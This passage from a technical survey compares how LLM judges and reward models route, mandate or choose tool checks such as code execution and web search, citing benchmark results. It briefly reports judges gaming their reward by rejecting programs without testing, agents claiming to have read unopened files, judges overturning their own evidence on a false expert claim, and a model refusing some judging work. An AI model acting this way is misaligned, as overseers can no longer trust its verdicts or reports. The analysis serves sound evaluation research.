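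The gain was much larger on hard code. Each of 310 pairs contained a correct solution to a competition problem and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution in only 26% to 42% of pairs. Tools raised the ArenaHard judge from 38% to 72%, and a judge running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31% to 71%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favored code written in the style of their own model family. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so 12 points of the ArenaHard judge's 34-point gain could come from losing this preference alone. Tools might add less if the same model had written both solutions.

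The results on mathematics were mixed. On 483 pairs from the RewardMATH test, tools raised the simplest judge's agreement from 75.4% to 92.8% and the ArenaHard judge's from 87.9% to 92.6%. But on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges using tools reached only around 56% agreement, and the ArenaHard judge did better without them. The wrong answer in each of these pairs was GPT-4o's own, so a judge running on the same model may repeat the mistake when it writes code to check the answer.

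On easy coding tasks, GPT-4-class judges already chose correctly more than 97% of the time, and adding the tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that code execution added noise. The value-of-a-check formula predicts such a loss when a judge defers to a tool less reliable than itself.

### Both errors in one system

A router can send a case to a tool that isn't needed or withhold one that is, and data from Findeis and colleagues give some idea of how often each happens. On 1,554 pairs about general chat and safety, which mostly fell outside the tools' domains, their system ran at least one tool on 26.1%, or about 400 pairs. On the sets the tools were meant for, it ran no tools on 0.2% of the hard code pairs, 0.3% of the mathematics pairs and 2.2% of the long factual pairs.

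The router sent 26.1% of outside cases to a tool, which is an upper limit on needless use there because some chat answers contain facts worth checking. The 2.2% is a rough guide to skipped checks, but it misses cases where the system ran a tool and failed to check the claim that mattered. The router was clearly biased towards checking, but this lowered no judge's accuracy on the outside cases by more than about two points.

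They also inspected 30 of the outside cases in which the system had used a tool and reached a wrong verdict. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. In some of these nine, the better answer refused a harmful request, but the system ran the fact tool and preferred the more factually correct answer. A web search can't settle whether a model should refuse, so the call was irrelevant, and its result distracted the system from that question.

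In 18 of the 30 cases, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. In six of those, the tool was also unsuitable, but leaving it out would not have corrected the verdict. The sample contains only failures in which a tool ran, so we can't tell from it how often the router chose badly overall.

Findeis and colleagues recommend limiting each tool to a narrow domain where it is very likely to help. They also suggest adding a tool that detects when a refusal is the better answer, since 740 of the 1,554 outside pairs concerned safety.

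In another test, GPT-4o had direct access to a code interpreter and web search, without the router or the rest of the system. Its agreement didn't notably improve on any of the four sets, and with the ArenaHard prompt it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. This suggests that GPT-4o needed more guidance than a list of tools. But the test also removed the special tool prompts and the final decision step, so it doesn't isolate the router's contribution.

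### Routing by the instruction

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, whose router reads only the user's instruction and selects a factuality verifier, an instruction-following verifier or both. The factuality verifier needs fewer searches because it checks only the facts on which two responses differ. The instruction-following verifier extracts requirements such as a word limit, then writes and runs Python code to test them.

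The system then calculates a score for response $y$ to instruction $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer. $A_x$ is the set of verifiers the router chose, and $a_i$ is the score from verifier $i$. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ were all 1 in the experiments. A response can therefore fail a check and still win if its preference score is high enough.

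Peng and colleagues measured how much routing errors reduce accuracy by replacing the router with a fixed choice of the right verifier for each test set. The table shows how often the system picked the better of two responses. The first two sets test factual correctness, and the third tests instruction following. Both underlying models date from 2024.

| | GPT-4o mini, router | GPT-4o mini, fixed choice | Llama3-8B, router | Llama3-8B, fixed choice |
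|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (chat) | 73.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge) | 68.2% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| IFBench | 75.5% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Routing errors lowered GPT-4o mini's scores by two to four points. They lowered Llama3-8B's scores by 13 and 20 points on the factual sets, so a weak router can remove most of the benefit of a good verifier. The verifier can be fixed in advance only when every case in a set is of the same kind, which won't be true of ordinary chat.

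Even when a claim goes to the right verifier, an outside source may not help. The factuality verifier could take its evidence from Google or from the model's parametric knowledge. With GPT-4o mini, the system averaged 72.5% using parametric knowledge and 70.3% using Google. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results caused the drop. Some of the drop may be chance. The same switch also moved two parts of IFBench by about 11 points in opposite directions, although a search should have little bearing on word limits and formats.

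### Routing by the type of reasoning

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a judge that decides whether a single solution is correct. The judge first checks that the solution is complete and consistent. It then picks a tool to suit the reasoning involved, solves the problem with that tool and compares the results. The table gives the accuracy of this judge and a plain judge on four sets, with both running on GPT-4o.

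| | Kind of reasoning | Tools chosen | Plain judge | VerifiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematical | Python 98.6%, logic solver 1.4% | 75% | 85% |
| StrategyQA | Common knowledge | Search 100% | 78% | 84% |
| ProverQA | Logical | Logic solver 100% | 75% | 77% |
| ReWild | Mixed | Python 84.5%, logic solver 11.2%, search 4.3% | 76% | 78% |

Han and colleagues take the tool choices as evidence that the judge selects tools well. But three of the sets contain only one kind of problem, so a fixed rule for each set would have made nearly the same choices. Only ReWild really tests tool selection, and its usage figures don't show whether each choice was right.

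The ProverQA result shows that even a perfectly matched tool may add little. The judge used the logic solver every time and gained only two points. The solver can only be as accurate as the formulas it receives, and a language model had to write them.

VerifiAgent also did poorly outside its intended use. In a comparison of judges on RM-Bench, You and colleagues ran it on the small open model Qwen3-8B. It picked the better response in 80.0% of mathematics pairs but only 41.3% of chat pairs. Three judges of similar size, trained to reason but given no tools, scored 76% to 84% on mathematics and 58% to 69% on chat. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Han and colleagues designed VerifiAgent to assess correctness, and people often choose between chat responses on other grounds. Still, the result shows why a router needs a fallback like the one Findeis and colleagues used.

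### Extracting only the claims that can be verified

Both routers treat each case as a whole. But a long answer usually mixes facts with advice, opinion and examples, so a judge may need to route each sentence separately. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores long answers after discarding everything a search can't verify.

*VeriScore* (2024) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with enough detail about time, place and the things involved to identify them in the real world. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" qualifies, but advice, fiction and subjective opinions don't. A model extracts the verifiable claims one sentence at a time, then each is checked by web search, much as in Findeis and colleagues' fact tool. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, keeps essentially the same definition.

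The number of verifiable claims varied greatly with the type of text. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.31 per sentence, while its short stories contained 0.03. If a judge ran a search for every sentence of a story, almost all of the searches would be irrelevant because there would be no claim to check.

Song and colleagues showed three people the claims extracted by their own method and by SAFE, and these judges preferred the new method's list in 334 of 360 judgements. SAFE had extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's final step, which removes claims not worth checking. This put SAFE at a disadvantage it would not have in ordinary use, though they report that the step sometimes removes verifiable claims too.

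### One answer with several kinds of claim

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how many days passed between the first two crewed Moon landings. The answer should be friendly, suit a class of ten-year-olds and include Python code that works out the number. The chatbot replies that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and Apollo 12 on 14 November 1969, which was 117 days later. It adds this code:

```python
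from datetime import date
print((date(1969, 11, 14) - date(1969, 7, 20)).days)
```

A judge could divide the work as follows.

| Part of the answer | Kind | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 | Fact | Web search | Right |
| Apollo 12 landed on 14 November 1969 | Fact | Web search | Wrong: it took off that day and landed on 19 November |
| The two dates are 117 days apart | Calculation | Python | Right |
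| The code works | Code | Run it | Runs and prints 117 |
| The tone suits ten-year-olds | Judgement | None | The judge decides by reading |

Running the code checks both the code and the calculation, so a separate call for the calculation would be redundant. But both use the same wrong date, and only the search finds that error. The judge then has to redo the calculation with the correct date, which gives 122 days.

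If the tone is fine, four of the five parts pass, and a judge that averaged them would score the answer at 80%. But the teacher asked for the number of days, and that number is wrong. A router can assign the checks, but the judge still has to work out how the parts depend on one another.

The systems described above would handle this answer differently. Findeis and colleagues' forms apply to the answer as a whole, so all three tools would probably run, and the final model would have to reconcile one failed fact with two successful calculations. RewardAgent's router receives only the teacher's request, which is enough to suggest a fact check. If the teacher had asked for a poem about the Moon, nothing in the request would indicate that the poem might contain a false date.

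Some experimental evidence supports leaving tone to the judge. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only rules about length, format or keywords, Python checks chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only rules about style or content, the Python checks scored 13.2% and the model 48.1%. Using code for the first kind of rule and the model for the second scored 58.1% overall, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the model alone. Many of these scores are below 50%, presumably because a method got no credit when it rated both responses equally.

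### Easy and hard claims of the same kind

The two landing dates are the same kind of claim, but nearly any current model can give the first correctly, while the second is easy to confuse with the launch date. A router that chooses checks only by the kind of claim will search for both, and the search for the first is probably redundant.

Findeis and colleagues' coding results show that this can also lower accuracy. Suppose half of a judge's coding cases are like their easy set and half are like their hard set. Without tools, the judge is right on about 97% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones. With tools, it is right on about 88% of the easy cases, taking the largest drop they found, and 72% of the hard ones. Overall, it would be right 67.5% of the time if it never ran code and 80% if it always did. If it ran code only on the hard cases, it would be right 84.5% of the time, but a router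 with a single category for code can't separate those cases from the easy ones.

Difficulty also affects how well the tool works. Han and colleagues' judge sent every ProverQA problem to the logic solver, but made the most errors on problems labeled hard and the fewest on easy ones. On StrategyQA, where the judge relied on search, they found no clear link between its errors and the number of steps a question required. The number of steps may therefore be a poor guide to difficulty when the main task is to find a fact.

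Even claims that meet the definition of "verifiable" may be hard to settle. When people compared 320 of Song and colleagues' extracted claims with search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. For example, the automatic verifier could not confirm the claim that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results didn't mention the two together, and the researchers searched extensively but found no evidence either way.

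The scoring method counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or is inconclusive. A judge that copied this rule would penalise answers for claims that are hard to look up, even when they are true.

A judge can account for difficulty by letting the router choose the tool and an uncertainty trigger decide whether to run it. In the Moon example, the judge could then skip the search for Apollo 11 and look up only Apollo 12. But if it was wrongly confident that Apollo 12 landed on 14 November, it would skip that search too, and lose the main advantage of routing.

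An operator could also use narrower categories, such as short functions and competition problems instead of just "code", test each one with and without the tool on labelled cases, and keep the tool only where it improves the verdicts. A router can also learn such distinctions from examples. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this for the choice between a judge that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

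## Mandatory checking against checking at the judge's discretion

In a mandatory pipeline, a programmer decides in advance which checks to run, and every case goes through the same steps. The language model fills in the contents of each step but can't skip any. The best-known examples check the facts in long answers.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored a long answer by the share of its facts that a trusted source supports. For an answer $y$ with a list of facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

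$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. Each fact is a short statement with one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Using the score means assuming that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues used biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly fit the assumptions. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a short, cautious answer can score higher than a fuller one.

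Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies an average score of 58.3%, and the annotation cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated the procedure and estimated the models' overall scores with an error of less than 2%.

Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in 2024. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, works in five steps:

1. **Split:** a model breaks the answer into single facts.
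2. **Make self-contained:** it rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" becomes "*The Devil's Advocate* was directed by Taylor Hackford".
3. **Test relevance:** it discards facts that have no bearing on the question.
4. **Search:** it writes a query and collects the results, five times per fact by default.
5. **Rate:** it reasons over the results and decides whether they support the fact.

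Each fact ends up with one of three labels, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists as supported, irrelevant and unsupported.

An answer with 40 relevant facts therefore needs 40 × 5 = 200 searches. It also needs about 320 model calls after the split, since each fact takes one call to rewrite, one to test, five to write queries and one to rate. Forty facts is not unusual, as the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from the search service Perplexity averaged 40.8. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, paid about a tenth of a cent per search, so the 200 searches would cost roughly 21 cents. SAFE runs all five searches for each fact even if the first result is enough to rate it.

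### How accurate SAFE turned out to be

According to Findeis and colleagues, Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human annotators. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues later tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each fact, and the majority label counted as correct.

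| | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE cost about an eighth of what Min and colleagues had paid people. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, did better and cost much less. It compares each fact with one Wikipedia page, then searches Google once if the page doesn't support the fact, so 40 facts need at most 40 searches. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's search results and suggest that the surplus results distracted the model. But BAFE also consults Wikipedia first, which suits biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches.

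FActScore's 70% agreement is consistent with its error of less than 2%, because the error is for a model's overall score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The human labels behind the two figures also differed, because Min and colleagues asked only whether Wikipedia supported a fact.

SAFE's accuracy outside biographies is less certain. Song and colleagues point out that its developers applied it to 38 topics but compared it with people only on biographies, and that its prompt for extracting facts was written with biographies in mind. When they examined what the relevance test removed from five texts, 42% of it was tautologies or statements that weren't claims, which the first step should never have extracted. You and colleagues call the general problem "upstream lock-in", where a mistake in an early step constrains every later one, however carefully the pipeline carries it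 out.

### Running code before judging it

When checking is mandatory for programs, the judge usually has to run the code before giving a verdict. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows what a judge can miss without doing so. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, read answers to 421 coding problems but couldn't run them. One of the models it judged had a fault of unknown origin, and 66.9% of that model's answers weren't valid Python, mostly because of a stray closing bracket.

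The judge approved 60.6% of these invalid answers, compared with 83.4% of the same model's valid ones. Overall, it approved about 68% of the faulty model's answers and 84% of those from the healthy model that the faulty one was derived from. Requiring approved answers to pass Python's syntax check as well would lower the faulty model's approval rate to about 28% and leave the healthy model's almost unchanged. The syntax check needs no tests and doesn't run the program.

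Running tests is a stricter requirement, but the tests can be faulty too, and a mandate to run them repeats the fault on every case. One of the two problem sets didn't tell models what to name their functions, so correct code could fail because the tests called a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names and collected new answers, the share of these problems that the healthy model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

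### The argument for mandates

The case for fixing the checks in advance has three premises:

1. Judges skip checks that they need.
2. Judges can't be relied on to notice when they need a check.
3. Running the same checks on every case makes verdicts comparable and auditable.

Judges skip needed checks, but how often varies greatly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Beyond the Verdict*. Their judge decides whether contest programs are correct and can write and run its own tests. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its tool calls fell from 4.9 per case to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the judge could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them.

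Recent frontier models checked far more reliably when the requirements were explicit. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) had six Claude and GPT models judge whether proposed antibodies met a list of requirements. The models chose their own tool calls, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with a fixed program's on 1,900 items. Five models matched the program on every item they ruled on, though one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, refused to judge 12%. The sixth, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught every violation but also reported some that weren't there.

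This result favours discretion, but discretion had little to offer in this setting. The tools could measure every requirement, so a fixed program could do the whole job. Most of the judges also made a few more calls than the program needed. They fetched results they already had, made separate calls they could have combined, or called the wrong tool.

The evidence that judges can't tell when they need a check is stronger. Some older judges' stated confidence separated their correct verdicts from their wrong ones little better than chance, and agents reviewing files often claimed to have read files they had never opened. FIRE, Xie and colleagues' fact-checking system, lets a model either rule on a claim or search for more evidence. Its search costs imply that GPT-4o-mini made about one search for every three claims when it could write out its reasoning, and about one per claim when it couldn't.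 Reasoning may have settled some claims without a search, but a threefold difference suggests that the prompt strongly affects whether a model treats a claim as needing more evidence.

Uniform checks make the procedure comparable, but the verdicts may still vary. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a pipeline that ran one search per claim, with its judge set to be as deterministic as possible. In a second run, the judge received exactly the same requests as in the first, but changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. The changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy was still comparable, though individual verdicts were less so.

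Mandatory checks make auditing easier because a missing one is obvious. When the judge decides what to check, an auditor can see from the log of tool calls what it checked, but must work out what it should have checked.

### The argument for discretion

A judge with discretion can skip checks on claims that don't need them and searches on claims that no search can settle. It can also investigate problems that the designer of a fixed list of checks didn't foresee.

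Many claims in common test sets need little checking. The table shows three systems' F1 scores for identifying false claims. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. The search counts are calculated from reported costs.

| | Searches per claim | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE, optional search | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FIRE, no search | 0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

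On FELM-WK and BingCheck, the judge scored almost no better with five compulsory searches than with none. On FacTool-QA, scores rose with the number of searches, which suggests that the judge that could choose whether to search skipped checks it needed. The datasets are small, and SAFE and FIRE use different prompts, so small differences in score mean little.

Requiring a search can lead a judge to wrong verdicts on claims that can't be settled. The tests in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* include 65 claims for which the right verdict is "not enough information". When the judge searched a small collection that often had nothing on the subject, it gave that verdict for 49 of them. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it did so for only 14 and called nearly all the others true or false. The Wikipedia search nearly always found something related, which the judge apparently mistook for evidence.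 A judge that chose when to search could make the same mistake, but a mandate creates that risk for every claim. This adds to the earlier evidence that needless output can make verdicts worse.

Fixed lists of checks also miss faults that their designers didn't foresee. One dataset used by Deng and colleagues contains 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before a user found an input that made them fail. A judge required only to run the standard tests would have accepted all of them. Their trained judge, which wrote its own tests, found a failing input for 50.7%.

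This is a good objection to a fixed list of tests but a weaker one to mandates in general, because an operator could require the judge to spend some minimum effort looking for a failing input and leave the method to the judge.

### Forced and optional checks on the same judge

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ran FIRE with GPT-4o-mini on 631 claims, of which 472 were true, with searching either optional or required at least once or at least twice. The table converts their costs and error rates into searches and correct verdicts.

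| | Searches per claim | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 0.66 | 84% | 74% | 81% |
| At least one | 1.25 | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| At least two | 1.31 | 79% | 77% | 78% |

They conclude that forcing searches raises costs without improving performance. That holds if accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one. Requiring one search caught about six more false claims but wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones. The requirement would therefore be worthwhile for an operator who considers a missed falsehood more than roughly twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, provided the extra searches are cheap. The last row is doubtful because a rule of at least two searches can't produce an average of 1.31. The model may not always have followed the rule.

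*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared one fixed search with designs that let the model search further. The same small judge, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, gave every verdict. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims. The table gives accuracy when the system searched the full collections.

| | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
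|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | about 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| One fixed search, repeated run | about 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Optional follow-up searches | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Agent free to choose its searches | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The extra freedom brought no clear benefit, since the two runs of the fixed search differ from each other about as much as they differ from the other designs. On FEVER, the agent passed complete evidence to the judge for 43 of 66 claims, compared with 54 for the fixed search. For five of the other 23 claims, the agent had found the complete evidence but didn't pass it on.

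Other comparisons favour mandatory checking. In the Urdu fact-checking tests, always searching in English as well as Urdu worked better than adding an English search only when Urdu results were scarce. These results come from small or older models, and a frontier judge might choose its checks better.

Whether a mandate pays depends on how badly the judge would choose without one. Suppose the judge would skip $k$ checks that it needs and correctly leave $m$ other cases unchecked. A mandate adds checks in both groups. If a needed check saves $G$ on average, each check costs $c$, and an unneeded result does average harm $h$ to the verdict, the mandate pays when

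$$k(G - c) > m(c + h).$$

Of the two invented judges in the earlier section on when a check is worth making, Judge A skipped 22 needed checks and correctly left 38 cases alone, while Judge B skipped 2 and correctly left 58 alone. If each check costs 5 cents and unneeded results do no harm, mandatory checking is worth its cost for Judge A when a needed check saves more than about 14 cents, and for Judge B when it saves more than $1.50.

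### When the judge checks and ignores the result

A judge that is required to run a check may still fail to act on the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, and instructed them to investigate before giving any verdict. They ran each case with and without a sentence falsely saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Adding the sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

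In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 were there, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it then deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

In most of the two Claude judges' wrong reversals (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7), the judge investigated much as it had before, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the opposite verdict. These shares are approximate because a panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, sorted the cases. Claude judges that took more turns were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict, so requiring more checks is unlikely to help them.

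Sometimes the judge skipped the decisive check. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's salary records but instead analysed an invented table of 12 employees. When the judge was told that an expert had found the work complete, it didn't count the rows in the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. Without that claim, it counted the rows, found about 300,000 employees, and marked the work as mostly incomplete. A mandatory row count would have supplied the missing evidence here, but the judge in the customer-records case already had all the evidence it needed.

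When code can settle a requirement, an operator can avoid the problem by having a program compute the verdict from the results, as the certificates described earlier do. A model is still needed to interpret evidence that code can't evaluate.

### A required minimum with optional extras

Some designs require a few cheap, decisive checks and leave the rest to the judge. Fetanat's syntax check works this way: an answer that fails can't be approved, and an answer that passes still needs the judge's approval. The minimum isn't enough on its own. With the syntax check in place, the judge still approved at least one of the faulty model's 128 answers on 66.5% of problems, while only 28.3% had an answer that passed the tests. (The missing function names account for some of the difference.)

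A program can also make later checks depend on earlier ones. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes judges that evaluate search agents by working through a tree of requirements. Once a critical requirement fails, the program skips the checks that depend on it, which saves time and money. This leaves no record of whether the agent met the remaining requirements, so the developers turn skipping off when they compare the judges with people.

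### No verdict without evidence

Another mixed design lets the judge choose its checks but requires it to cite evidence for its verdict. Brown and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.6, which had to list the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the work only if every requirement had support. Wrong reversals fell only from 18% to 16%. One possible reason is that the rule required evidence for passing the work but not for failing it, and on most task sets the false statement was better at making judges fail good work than pass bad work.

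For programs, requiring evidence works better for rejections than for acceptances, because a failing input is stronger evidence than a passed test. However, on the 1,046 faulty programs that had passed standard tests, the judge trained by Deng and colleagues rejected 83.4% but found a failing input for only 50.7%. Requiring one for every rejection would therefore have blocked correct rejections of about a third of the programs.

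The rules in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* are stricter, since a program replaces any unsupported verdict with "not enough information". In one example, the judge found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but entered "supported". The program detected the mismatch and replaced the verdict. In this case and four like it, the program could have recovered the right verdict from the judge's ratings of the evidence.

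Across 293 claims, the rules replaced 24 verdicts with "not enough information". Ten of the original verdicts had been right, five had been wrong and became right, and nine were wrong both before and after. On the real-world claims, correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. Most of that loss came from an extra review of claims that report what someone said. This review withheld ten verdicts, seven of them right, and it sometimes misclassified claims. For example, it treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a report because it parsed "states" as a verb.

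These counts treat withholding a verdict as no better than giving a wrong one. The rules look better if withheld cases go to a person, since they withheld 14 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones. They would then be worth using if sending a case to a person were less than 14/24, or about 58%, as bad as a wrong verdict. The mix of right and wrong verdicts withheld depends on the judge. In a separate test of ten judges on the same evidence, with slightly different rules, the program withheld 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones. One judge lost 15 correct verdicts overall, mostly because it often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim.

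### Abstaining when a check fails

A check can fail to settle a claim because it finds nothing, because the evidence conflicts, or because the tool breaks. Many pipelines don't allow for unsettled claims. BAFE, like the scoring method of Song and colleagues, counts a fact against the answer when its searches are inconclusive. Even a system that can abstain should record tool failures separately, as the one in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does, because a crashed search provides no evidence about the claim and may only need repeating.

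Abstention makes accuracy figures easy to misread. Suppose one judge rules on 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 right, while another rules on all 100 and gets 85 right. The first is 95% accurate on the cases it decides but leaves 40 undecided. You et al. therefore recommend reporting the share of cases decided alongside accuracy. This share can vary widely even under a fixed procedure. When the ten judges read identical evidence, between 8% and 38% of the claims with a definite answer ended as "not enough information", depending on the judge.

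## Training judges to decide when to call a tool

Giving a judge a tool doesn't teach it when to use it. Xu and colleagues had two small open models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, choose the better of two responses on six benchmarks, with and without a Python interpreter. The interpreter raised accuracy in three of the 12 comparisons, by at most 0.4 percentage points, and lowered it in the other nine, by up to 8.8 points. Their summary of the gains as under 1% or negative is less accurate for pointwise scoring, where Qwen3-4B gained more than five points on two benchmarks, though Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on all six.

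With code execution, the pairwise accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, a set of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive calls, which sometimes meant the model reached the turn limit before it had finished.

### Copying another model's decisions

Attempts to train judges to make this decision go back to *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Themis, a reward model built on the open model Vicuna-7B. Before scoring an answer, Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls it if so, and explains what the result implies. It has seven tools, including a calculator, a translator and a web search.

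Themis learned by imitating examples made with GPT-4. For each example, GPT-4 decided when and how to call a tool, people ran the tools, and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning that followed. Li and colleagues also included examples without tool calls so that Themis would learn that some cases don't need a tool.

On its own test of 1,469 answer pairs, Themis chose the better answer 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for a Vicuna-7B reward model without tools. The difference varied widely by tool. On translation questions, Themis scored 90.9% against 33.7% for the model without tools, but on questions that called for a Google search it scored 64.9% against 72.4%. The test groups questions by the tool they call for, so the scores give little evidence of whether Themis could avoid needless calls.

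A student model trained by imitation also learns to call tools when its teacher would. GPT-4 can do sums that Vicuna-7B can't, so the student may need a tool call that would be redundant for its teacher.

### How TIR-Judge earns its reward

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the judge learns from its own attempts. Xu and colleagues used it to train TIR-Judge, which counted letters with Python in the first section's example. Most of their 26,361 training cases involve mathematics, code, reasoning or following instructions, and the other 5,000 (19%) concern general helpfulness or safety.

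The judge makes eight attempts at each case, with up to three tool calls in each, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

$$R = R_c \times \bigl(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\bigr).$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge stays within three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format and, on helpfulness and safety cases, the judge made no tool call. The bracketed term is 1 when both of its conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

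The table shows the reward for a correct, properly formatted verdict in four cases.

| Case | How the judge reached its verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | One working program | 1 |
| Counting letters | Reading alone | 1 |
| Counting letters | Code that crashed, or a fourth call | 0.1 |
| Safety prompt | One working program that settled the question | 0.1 |

A judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however well it checked. In the second row, an attempt without code is assumed to count as free of errors, because otherwise safety cases could never earn the full reward.

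The judge has two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and alternates between reinforcement learning and imitating its own correct attempts. It keeps one correct attempt per case, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. This preference is the main thing that discourages redundant calls, because the reward is the same for one working call as for three.

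### Does the reward teach discretion?

When tools are allowed, the reward leaves the judge a real choice about whether to call one. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ by reading and $q$ with code, and a share $e$ of its attempts with code contain an error, whether or not the verdict is right. Its expected reward is $p$ without code and $q(1-0.9e)$ with it. If $q = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, the expected reward with code is about 0.91, so the judge does better by calling when reading alone would be right less than 91% of the time. Without the penalty for code errors, that threshold would be only slightly higher, at 95%.

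On helpfulness and safety cases, a judge that calls a tool gets an average reward of only $0.1q$, where $q$ is its accuracy with the tool. Guessing between two answers gets about 0.5, so calling is never the better choice. Suppose a user asks for a friendly email of exactly 150 words, and the dataset labels this a helpfulness case. If the judge is right 60% of the time by reading and 99% of the time by counting the words with a tool, its average reward is 0.60 for reading and 0.099 for counting. Training will therefore teach it to skip a check that would raise its accuracy by 39 percentage points.

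Xu and colleagues adopted this rule to discourage unnecessary calls, and most calls on such prompts are probably unnecessary. But the rule depends on which dataset a case came from, not on whether code could settle it. Like a router, it fixes in advance which cases the judge won't check.

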